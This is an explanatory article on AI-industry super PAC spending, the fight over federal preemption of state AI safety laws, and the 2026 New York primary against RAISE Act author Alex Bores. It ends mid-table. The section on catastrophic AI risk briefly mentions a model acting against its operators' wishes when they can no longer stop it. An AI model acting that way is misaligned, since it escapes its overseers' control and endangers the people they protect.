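# Industry-funded political spending and the partisan coding of AI risk

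## Super PACs, AI safety laws and what partisan coding means

Industry-funded political spending on artificial intelligence (AI) is a new feature of American elections. Since August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry have funded super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money. These committees support candidates who favour light regulation and attack some of the politicians who wrote AI safety laws. Donors who want stricter rules have also contributed money. Over the same period, some officials and investors have described concern about AI risk as "doomerism" or as a partisan cause.

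The spending and the labels raise the question of whether voters and legislators would weigh evidence that an AI system is dangerous or first check which side it helps. American opinion on climate change split by party, and the split hardened disputes over the science. The same could happen with AI risk, or people's views on it could remain only weakly related to their party.

### How a super PAC works

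Federal law limits what one person may give a candidate to $3,500 per election, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC)'s *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). A primary and a general election count separately, so a donor can give one candidate $7,000 across the two. The same donor can give up to $5,000 a year to an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which collects money and passes it on to candidates. Corporations cannot give to candidates.

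Super PACs work outside these caps. The FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC* explains that a super PAC may take unlimited money from individuals, companies, unions and other PACs, as long as none of it goes to a candidate as cash, free services or advertising planned with the campaign. Setting one up takes little paperwork. A committee must file a form within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a year. Super PACs make independent expenditures, mostly advertisements and canvassing that urge voters to elect or defeat a named candidate. Leading the Future, which AI investors and executives fund, is a super PAC.

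A super PAC's independence from a campaign is defined narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's 2016 guide *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains that the two may not communicate about certain strategic information or about timing. Determining whether a particular contact breaks that rule can be very complicated. Candidates may attend a super PAC's fundraising events, but they may not ask for more than the ordinary contribution limit. The law also doesn't require a super PAC's advertisements to address the issue that motivated its donors, so a committee funded by AI investors may run advertisements about immigration or crime.

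The other vehicle is the 501(c)(4) nonprofit, an advocacy organisation named after a section of the tax code. According to Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, it may lobby without limit and may campaign for or against candidates so long as campaigning is not its primary activity. It attracts some donors because the public generally cannot see who gave. Chung (2023) told a House committee that these groups need not give their donors' names even to the tax authorities.

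| | Candidate's campaign | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that one person may give | $3,500 per election | No limit | No limit |
| Corporate money | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who controls the spending | The candidate | The committee, without coordination | The nonprofit, without coordination |
| Share of work that may be campaigning | All | All | Less than its primary activity |
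| Donors' names | Public above $200 | Public above $200 | Generally private |

Spending becomes public faster than donors' names. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee must report within 48 hours each time its spending in a race reaches $10,000. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Money for a candidate and money against the opponent count towards the same total. Donors' names appear only in the committee's regular reports, which are quarterly or monthly according to PolicyRisk's *Title 52 Voting and Elections*, a summary of the statute. Someone who gives in the final two weeks can therefore stay unnamed until after the election.

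The disclosure gap is larger when a nonprofit funds a super PAC. If the nonprofit gives $5 million, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, and the people who supplied the money may never be named. The FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers* explains that a nonprofit must also report campaign advertisements it buys directly, but that filing mostly shows where the money went.

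### What the 2010 rulings changed

Before 2010, a corporation that wanted to pay for advertisements for or against a candidate generally had to use a PAC funded by voluntary, limited donations. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a senator running for president, and wanted to offer it on cable within 30 days of the primaries. On 21 January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not ban such spending, holding that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption", in the words of the FEC summary of *Citizens United v. FEC*. The Court kept the ban on corporate contributions to candidates and upheld the disclosure rules. USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* counts five of the nine justices for lifting the spending ban and eight for keeping the disclosure rules.

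Super PACs came from a second case two months later. SpeechNow.org, a group that planned only independent spending, challenged the $5,000 cap on what it could accept from each person. The trial court had refused to suspend the cap, partly because it thought wealthy donors would hide behind "dubious and misleading names". On 26 March 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington extended the Supreme Court's premise that independent spending cannot corrupt to cover gifts to groups that do only that kind of spending. It struck down the cap but kept the registration and reporting rules, according to the FEC's account of *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*.

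Supporters of super PACs see them as a way to exercise free speech without spending limits. Critics reply that many are legally separate from a campaign but operate as extensions of it, so they are not independent in practice. Both parties have proposed campaign finance bills in recent Congresses, but no major amendment has become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025).

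### Catastrophic AI risk and the laws about it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm. Someone might use a model to make a pathogen, a model might fail inside a system that many lives depend on, or a model might act against its operators' wishes when they can no longer stop it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. AI safety laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly let companies build what they like but require them to show how they manage the danger. The fullest federal version is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026. According to Capitol Releases, it would require model cards (public documents describing a model and its tests), written risk management plans, independent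 audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with requirements that grow with the size of the developer.

Many state AI laws deal with deepfakes, robocalls, self-driving cars, children's safety online or discrimination by automated systems, rather than with catastrophe. Most federal proposals for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, would have covered both kinds.

### The preemption fight, 2025 to 2026

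In the spring of 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's budget and tax bill. White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. State officials of both parties opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who was worried about its effect on child safety and privacy laws, reached a deal with Senator Ted Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed during the all-night voting session, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

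The 99-1 vote is weak evidence of how senators view catastrophic AI risk. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles. A senator could have voted to strike the moratorium to protect laws like these while thinking talk of AI catastrophe absurd.

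Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but then dropped the measure from the annual defence bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it "controversial" and described both sides as "kind of dug in" (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

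An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the states kept legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported that by June 2026 they were "increasingly" doing what Trump had warned them against. Illinois had just passed a safety bill for the most advanced models. But on 14 May Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the act by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out that sequence, along with a Federal Trade Commission proposal of 1 July to treat some state AI laws as already preempted. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of these steps and says the commission has no such authority.

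*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have preempted state AI laws for three years in exchange for federal rules on frontier models. A safety group complained that it did too little. The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July with three sponsors from each party. It would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but leave most other state laws in place. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would both override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

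As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. Democrats take over the House in January, and Trahan now proposes "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but let states keep stricter ones. That would give the industry much less than the single rulebook it wants.

### Partisan coding, party gap and polarization

The parties did not divide neatly over preemption, which is one reason to define terms before asking whether AI risk has become a partisan issue. *Partisan coding* is the process by which people come to recognise a belief or policy as belonging to one party or side. The *party gap* is the share of Democrats who hold a view minus the share of Republicans who hold it, and *polarization* is the growth of that gap over time.

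The gap between the parties and the total can lead to different conclusions. Suppose pollsters ask equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the answers later change in one of two ways.

| Invented figures | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 62% | 58% | 4 points | 60% |
| Later survey, concern spreads | 82% | 78% | 4 points | 80% |
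| Later survey, parties separate | 76% | 48% | 28 points | 62% |

If concern spreads, it rises by 20 points without polarization. If the parties separate, polarization is 24 points but the national total barely changes, so reporting only the total would miss the split.

Partisan coding can also appear before a large partisan gap in opinion. Voters may learn that "Democrats are the ones who worry about AI" some time before they adjust their own opinions, so a poll that asks which party holds a view can detect coding while the gap is still small. Question wording matters too, because a Republican may think the danger is real and still distrust a new federal regulator. A gap on "should government regulate AI?" reflects ordinary political disagreement, while a gap on "could this system help someone make a weapon?" concerns the evidence.

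### How money could change the reception of evidence

If a government laboratory reported that a new model had given an untrained person working instructions for making a pathogen, political money could affect what happened next in at least three ways.

Super PAC spending could frighten legislators. If a committee spends heavily against one sponsor of a safety law, colleagues who have never met the donors may decide that the subject is not worth the trouble, even if they fully believe what the laboratory says. This can happen without any voter changing their mind or any advertisement mentioning AI. The 2010 rulings hardly address this effect, because they concerned corrupt bargains between donors and candidates, and a threat requires no bargain. If fear is at work, safety bills should lose sponsors or grow weaker after a well-publicised attack, while poll results stay flat. The effect should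 be strongest among members facing a serious primary or a competitive race and weakest among those about to retire. If the target wins anyway, colleagues might instead conclude that supporting such bills is less risky than they feared.

Political spending could also persuade voters directly, as ordinary advertising does. This would require the advertisements to talk about AI, so their content is the first thing to check. If they did persuade voters, those who saw them would doubt the laboratory's report more than similar voters in districts where the advertisements did not run. Democrats and Republicans would shift in roughly the same direction, so the gap between the parties might not change.

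The last route is elite cues, which are signals from politicians or other prominent figures that tell followers which position is their side's. An expensive campaign against a safety advocate makes news, and people may learn from the coverage that worrying about AI belongs to one party. Through motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether its conclusion suits one's group, the same report then reassures one party's voters and looks like propaganda to the other's. If this is happening, opinion should move in opposite directions by party, fastest among people who follow politics closely, including those in places where no advertisement ran. Experimenters can test for it by showing two groups the same finding, endorsed by a Republican for one group and by a Democrat for the other. A committee that backs candidates of both parties under a bland name sends a less clear cue than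 one that spends on a single side, so the effect depends on how the money is spread and whether reporters trace it.

These signs overlap in real cases. A Republican legislator who drops a safety bill may fear the donors or may have noticed that the bill now looks Democratic. Donors may also be following a partisan split that already existed. If a party gap opened before August 2025, committees formed later cannot have caused it, and a president can signal a party position without spending money. Separating the effects of spending from those of political rhetoric therefore requires evidence from places or periods in which only one was present.

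## Leading the Future and the industry's campaign committees

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, took its methods from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on the 2024 congressional elections through a super PAC called Fairshake. The two super PACs share a major donor and a strategist. Fairshake is two years older, so its record gives some idea of what this kind of spending can achieve and whether it pushes an issue towards one party.

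### Fairshake in 2024

FactCheck.org's profile *Fairshake* lists the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple Labs and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the committee's main donors. The venture firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, also gave their own money. Fairshake's sister committee Defend American Jobs supported Republicans, and another, Protect Progress, supported Democrats. A news profile also titled *Fairshake* put the three committees' spending on the 2024 elections at about $139 million, while CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) put it at $200 million.

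Fairshake's first large target was Katie Porter, a Democratic representative running in California's Senate primary. It spent about $10 million on advertisements attacking her integrity, and she lost to Adam Schiff. Accounts of its motive conflict. Bloomberg's *Crypto's Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024) reported that Porter had voted against bills the industry wanted, but Mueller wrote that she had taken no real position on the industry (*Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, 2025). According to FactCheck.org, Fairshake reportedly opposed her because it saw her as a future ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of cryptocurrency platforms. Porter blamed an "onslaught of billionaires" for her defeat, and a spokesperson for one of the crypto super PACs thanked her for the credit, according to Fortune (2024).

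Defend American Jobs spent its largest sum, $40.13 million, in Ohio to help Bernie Moreno, a Republican who had started a blockchain company, against Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown led by six points before the spending began in August, and by October Bloomberg considered the race too close to call. Moreno won, and Tim Scott, the Republican who took over the committee, later said that the industry "put Bernie Moreno in the Senate". But Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points on the same day, which would have endangered any Democrat there. Fairshake's advertisements almost never mentioned cryptocurrency, so voters had little reason to think the contest concerned it. The ones supporting Moreno praised his family and his views on energy.

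In most House races the committees spent far less, often on candidates who were likely to win anyway. They spent about $500,000 each supporting Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Mark Messmer, an Indiana Republican. Mueller found that 61 of the 65 races they entered also drew money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), its super PAC or its employees, though some overlap was inevitable because AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates. A person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations told Mueller that it entered some races "to get the headline, because they knew it might be a sure thing". A Fairshake spokesperson called Mueller's story "all BS".

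The timing of two attacks does fit the insider's version. AIPAC's super PAC had been spending against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York for a month and against Representative Cori Bush of Missouri for nearly two months before Fairshake joined with much smaller sums. Both lost their primaries, and Fairshake took partial credit.

A committee that backs likely winners can build an impressive record while changing few results, but that record may still frighten candidates. Fairshake stayed out of Nevada's Senate race, yet both candidates added friendly language about cryptocurrency to their websites. A source told Bloomberg that Fairshake's backers counted this as a success, whether the candidates hoped for money or wanted to avoid an attack.

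### What Congress did on cryptocurrency afterwards

In July 2025 Congress gave the crypto industry part of what it wanted by passing a law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that hold a fixed value against the dollar. Several members whom Fairshake had helped elect sat on the committees that drafted it. The industry cared more about the Clarity Act, a bill to settle which agencies regulate cryptocurrency and how strictly. The House passed that bill the same month by 294 votes to 134, with 78 Democrats in favour, according to Axios' *House passes sweeping crypto market structure bill* (2025). In the Senate, a motion to take up the bill failed by 49 to 50 on 15 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) attributed the failure to entrenched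 Democratic opposition.

It is hard to say how much the spending contributed to this, because Trump had urged Congress to pass both bills, according to Fortune (2026), and Republicans controlled both chambers.

Cryptocurrency also became more partisan while Fairshake, a committee with arms in both parties, was paying for goodwill, though the division began earlier. Fortune's 2024 article described cryptocurrency as not quite a partisan issue as late as 2022. Then the collapse of the exchange FTX alarmed many Democrats, and Republicans grew angry at how the Biden administration's Securities and Exchange Commission policed the industry. Fairshake's money may have helped to keep 78 House Democrats friendly, but its largest single investment helped unseat a senior Democratic senator. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and Fairshake donor, called that spending decision "short sighted and stupid"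 in an email to other donors and said he would stop giving. Fairshake and its affiliates also spent about $20 million on the Democratic Senate candidates Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, half of what they spent on Moreno.

### Who founded Leading the Future

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025. The group hoped to repeat Fairshake's success, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SiliconANGLE (2025). Its founders called it the first comprehensive, bipartisan effort by the AI industry to elect sympathetic candidates, and said supporters had committed more than $100 million.

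Their launch statement, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), listed supporters that included Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife Anna Brockman; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir; Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine; and Conway, who had broken with Fairshake over Ohio. OpenAI was not on the list. Journalists often call the network "OpenAI-linked", which is accurate in that Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, but the Brockmans gave as individuals.

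The two strategists in charge come from opposite parties. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a campaign firm that has worked for more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York, both Democrats. He is also a spokesman for Fairshake.

The organisation divides its work by party in the same way as Fairshake.

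| Body | Type | Role | Known sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Collects large donations and passes them on | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, the Brockmans, Perplexity |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Supports Republicans | Leading the Future, plus $250,000 from a company linked to Lonsdale |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Supports Democrats | Leading the Future, plus $500,000 from Conway |
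| American Mission Florida | State committee | Supports Republican Byron Donalds for governor | Leading the Future |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Campaigns on AI policy | $5 million from Leading the Future; other donors not public |

By late April 2026 the parent committee had reported no independent expenditures. It had given $10 million each to American Mission and Think Big, which bought the advertisements. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that wants stricter enforcement of election-money rules, noted that the two affiliates' websites carried almost identical mission statements, one for Republican candidates and one for Democrats. A Republican voter who reads the small print on an advertisement therefore sees the name of a committee that supports only Republicans, and that name has nothing to do with AI.

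Build American AI, a nonprofit, can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI without naming its funders. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, explained that nonprofits avoid most election reporting if such advertisements leave out phrases like "vote for" or "defeat". In May 2026 Wired reported that Build American AI was paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry and to present Chinese AI as a threat. The Tech Oversight Project complained in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) that viewers were not told about the payments and that the campaign sought out "left-of-center" influencers. If the campaign did seek them out, the network was trying to reach people on the left with its message about China rather than tie the industry's case to one party.

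### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the size of Leading the Future differ by more than a factor of two, because they count different things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | August 2025 | Money that supporters had promised |
| $50.3 million | End of 2025 | Money the super PAC reported to the FEC |
| $125 million | End of 2025 | The network's own total for all its bodies |
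| Over $75 million | July 2026 | The super PAC's receipts since its founding |
| Over $140 million | April 2026 | The network's own total for all its bodies |

The $50.3 million is the most reliable of these figures because the committee had to itemise it. NOTUS found that Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz had given $12.5 million each, nearly all of the total. Think Big and American Mission reported receiving another $10.75 million, but $10 million of that had come from Leading the Future, so adding up the three committees' receipts would count it twice. Outside donors had given the three super PACs about $51 million by the end of the year.

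That leaves about $74 million of the announced $125 million. Some of it was probably in groups that do not report to the FEC. The network said it had $70 million in cash, while its three federal super PACs reported just under $50 million, so the nonprofit and any state committees would have held the other $20 million or so.

The rest may have been promises. The super PAC received $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. If the whole $125 million had already arrived, this should have raised the network's total to about $150 million. The network announced "more than $140 million", so it had probably counted part of the new money before receiving it. Not every promise was kept, as Brockman later cancelled a second donation. The super PAC had about $51 million at the end of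 March, moved $20 million to its affiliates over the next three months and finished June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It can't have raised much in those three months.

Critics' figures may count some donations twice. Campaign Legal Center listed $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million from each of its founders and $25 million from the Brockmans, a total of $125 million. But WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) put the super PAC's receipts at a little over $75 million as late as July. The figures agree if the founders' $50 million and the firm's $50 million are the same money, which is possible because FEC records may list a partnership's gift under both the firm and its partners.

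### The case for one rulebook

Leading the Future promised at its launch to oppose "policies that stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or delay AI's benefits, as well as "those who support that agenda". Vlasto told CNBC that the group wants a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". NOTUS called such language an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

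There is a serious argument behind the slogan. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily sell one version in Ohio and another in New York. Suppose one state requires companies to report a safety incident within three days, another allows fifteen, and the two define "incident" differently. The company must either run separate reporting systems or apply the strictest rule everywhere. If it applies the strictest rule, one legislature sets policy for the whole country, including 49 states whose voters did not elect it. Legal work also costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so a patchwork of state laws may protect the biggest developers from competition. If the main danger is a weapon or a foreign power, the federal government has the classified information and the scientists to judge it.

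These costs depend on how much state laws differ, and states can reduce the differences by copying each other. New York moved closer to California's law when Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting rules and penalties before she signed it. Leading the Future supported the final version but later spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the stronger one. Vlasto cites this support as proof that the group does not oppose state laws in principle. The small-company argument is weaker against these two laws, which mainly apply to developers of the most advanced models.

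The harder objection is that Congress has not written the single rulebook, so overriding state laws now would leave developers with fewer rules rather than clearer ones. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, described "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". Leading the Future's main opponents accept part of its argument. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the pro-regulation group Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington adopted a comprehensive federal approach. The dispute is mostly over how strict the federal rules must be before state laws give way, and whether states may go beyond them. The floor preemption that Representative Trahan proposes would address Lieu's objection but keep much of the patchwork of state laws.

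### What voters saw in Texas

The Texas congressional primaries of March 2026 were an early test of the network's approach. Retirements and Republican redistricting had left many seats without an incumbent. The Texas Tribune found that three AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven candidates by mid-March. American Mission spent the most. The other two belong to the rival network around Public First Action, which wants stricter safeguards.

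| Candidate | Party | Committee | Approximate spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober | Republican | American Mission | $747,000 |
| Tom Sell | Republican | American Mission | $579,000 |
| Jessica Steinmann | Republican | American Mission | $511,000 |
| Jace Yarbrough | Republican | American Mission | $130,000 |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Defending Our Values | $480,000 |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Defending Our Values | $234,000 |
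| Colin Allred | Democrat | Jobs and Democracy | $150,000 |

American Mission's television advertisement for Gober called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The closest it came to mentioning AI was a line about investing in Texas technology to "defeat China". An advertisement for Steinmann promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and lower the cost of living. Most of the committees' advertisements did not mention AI. The Tribune linked this to polls in which most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centres near their homes.

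Texas was typical. Most ads in the Tech Oversight Project's public library of AI super PAC advertising do not discuss AI as a campaign issue, its researchers say (Jenkins 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). The library opened in June and by August held more than 175 ads for federal and state candidates. The early attack on Bores in New York was an exception, warning that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

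Advertisements like those in Texas can hardly persuade voters that AI is safe. Viewers of the Gober commercial would have learned that he supports Trump and can win a fight, but nothing about catastrophic AI risk or which party worries about AI. Both networks spent mainly on Republicans in Texas, because that was where the open seats were. Mealer, whom the pro-regulation side supported, told the Tribune that she looked forward to helping the Trump administration put its AI framework into law. Voters could not have worked out the Republican position on AI regulation from the donors' choices, because both sides backed Republicans.

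The money could still affect parties through the choice of candidates. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the committees support people who already agree with them, a strategy to "elect kindred spirits". In a safe seat, the primary largely decides who goes to Congress. If American Mission repeatedly helps Republicans who favor light regulation win such primaries, Republicans in Congress could become more uniform on AI even if Republican voters' opinions do not change. Think Big is trying to do the same among Democrats, and any success would move the parties in Congress closer together on AI.

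It is still unclear how many nominations the money decided. CNBC counted 25 primary wins and one loss among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by the end of June, with two races still to come. But the group often chose strong candidates. It stayed out of the first round of Sell's primary and spent $579,000 only after he had won 40 percent of the vote, more than double anyone else's share. American Mission may have made more of a difference for Gober, since it paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf.

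Legislators, unlike viewers, know who is paying for the ads. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which studies money in politics, told the Tribune that policymakers will listen to an industry that spends like this, "and may be afraid of making them angry". Fairshake's backers had welcomed the same kind of fear in Nevada.

The network's critics have done more than its advertisements to associate it with a party. In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other groups wrote to Democratic members of Congress whom Leading the Future had endorsed, including Gomez and Representative Josh Gottheimer, both of whom had benefited from Fairshake's money in 2024. The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), cited the network's connections to the Trump administration and its support for preemption. The release thus presents opposition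 to state AI laws to Democrats as Trump's position.

NBC News reported in October 2025 that the White House was annoyed by the new super PAC, Leading the Future, which planned to support candidates of both parties. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had promoted preemption, backed a separate group, Innovation Council Action. According to Axios, the group planned to score legislators by their support for Trump's AI agenda. The scorecard would tie AI policy to Trump far more openly than any ad American Mission ran in Texas.

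### Meta, Google and the state capitals

Most of the laws that the industry objects to come from state legislatures, and some companies are funding state campaigns. Meta funds super PACs that are prepared to spend $65 million on state-level candidates in this election cycle, including in California, Illinois and Texas. Jenkins, who cited the New York Times for the figure, also described California Leads, a $10 million super PAC that Meta and Google set up to support candidates for the California legislature. Neither company answered his request for comment. The companies themselves fund these committees, while Leading the Future gets its money mainly from investors and executives.

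The $65 million is a budget, and by August the Tech Oversight Project had counted a little over $20 million of AI money in state-level races, mostly from Meta and Google. In the Texas primaries, a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on contests for the legislature and for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Meta has data centre campuses in Texas, and the leaders of both legislative chambers have made data centres a priority for 2027. A friendly legislature may therefore matter to Meta as much for water and electricity as for rules on AI models, so the spending is weak evidence of its views on AI catastrophe.

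Leading the Future has also entered state politics. Jenkins found that it had endorsed 18 candidates for state legislatures in eight states, all Republicans. That list comes closer to a partisan signal than anything else in the network's record. The network also spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas, and pledged $5 million to support Donalds in Florida. Public First also backed Donalds, although it defends state AI laws and Leading the Future wants a national framework. Public First's advertisements praised him for apparently opposing the federal override of state AI laws.

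Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told Jenkins that protecting people while encouraging innovation is "very difficult" on a "state-by-state basis". Moffatt has said that states "play a critical role in getting this right". The two statements are consistent if the group wants state legislators who will pass few AI laws until Congress acts.

### The Delaware companies

American Mission and Think Big report their spending to the FEC, but nearly all of it goes to two companies the public knows very little about. On 5 May 2026 Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint asking the FEC to investigate. American Mission had sent 94.4 percent of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had sent 96.8 percent to Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, give a mail centre in Nevada as their address and have no website. Campaign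 Legal Center found no clients for them outside the Leading the Future network, yet the super PACs reported paying them for services ranging from polling and television production to direct mail and bank fees.

By May the two companies had received about $10.5 million. By late October American Mission had reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, and Think Big had reported spending $21.3 million through Lantern, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept.

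The complaint concerns who received the money, not who donated it. A super PAC must name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. In 1983 the FEC excused a presidential campaign from listing its advertising firm's suppliers, because the firm was independent, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern meet none of those conditions and exist to hide the real contractors.

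In one precedent, a 1996 Senate candidate in Louisiana paid for telephone canvassing through a media company to conceal that the work came from a firm connected to the white supremacist David Duke. The FEC treated this as a violation and reached a settlement. The evidence against the AI committees is circumstantial by comparison, because no public document shows who owns the two companies or whom they paid.

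Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that contractors may not want the public to know they work against AI regulation. Political firms also tend to serve one party and face pressure to stay loyal to it, so a firm might not want its name tied to a network that funds both parties. Disclosure also matters because a contractor who works for both a candidate and a supposedly independent super PAC can carry plans from one to the other, and outsiders cannot check for that if they do not know who the contractors are.

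Leading the Future told Wired that its practices are legal and did not respond to The Intercept. Its defence has some support from a 2022 decision on another committee, in which three FEC commissioners held that a super PAC must disclose where its money ends up only when the company it pays merely passes the money on. Campaign Legal Center considers that reading wrong, and would presumably say that Summit Ridge and Lantern did merely pass the money on. Both accusers have interests of their own. Campaign Legal Center campaigns for wider disclosure rules, and The Intercept has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024. In late October the FEC still lacked enough commissioners to act on the complaint, so there was no ruling before the November election.

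## Alex Bores and the New York primary of June 2026

Think Big, the arm of Leading the Future that supports Democrats, spent about $8.15 million trying to defeat Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for the seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Groups that want stricter AI rules spent more than twice as much to help him. As of late June, it was the only race that both sides of the industry had fought over, according to Adam Kovacevich, the head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress (interviewed in Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

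Alex Bores narrowly lost the Democratic primary on 23 June in New York's 12th District, which covers the middle of Manhattan. The district votes so heavily Democratic that the primary effectively chose its next representative.

### What the RAISE Act requires

Bores has a master's degree in computer science and was a data scientist at Palantir before he entered politics. He introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes championed it in the State Senate. Micah Lasher, who would beat Bores in the congressional primary, was the bill's second sponsor in the Assembly, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025).

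The law covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, requires such a company to post a "frontier AI framework" on its website. The framework describes how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside testers. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

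A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority such as the police if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file a required report, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or doesn't follow its own framework.

Under this law the company, rather than the state, sets the thresholds for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the state can punish the company for ignoring them. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 went further and barred large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

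| | Text passed in June 2025 | Final text, in force from January 2027 |
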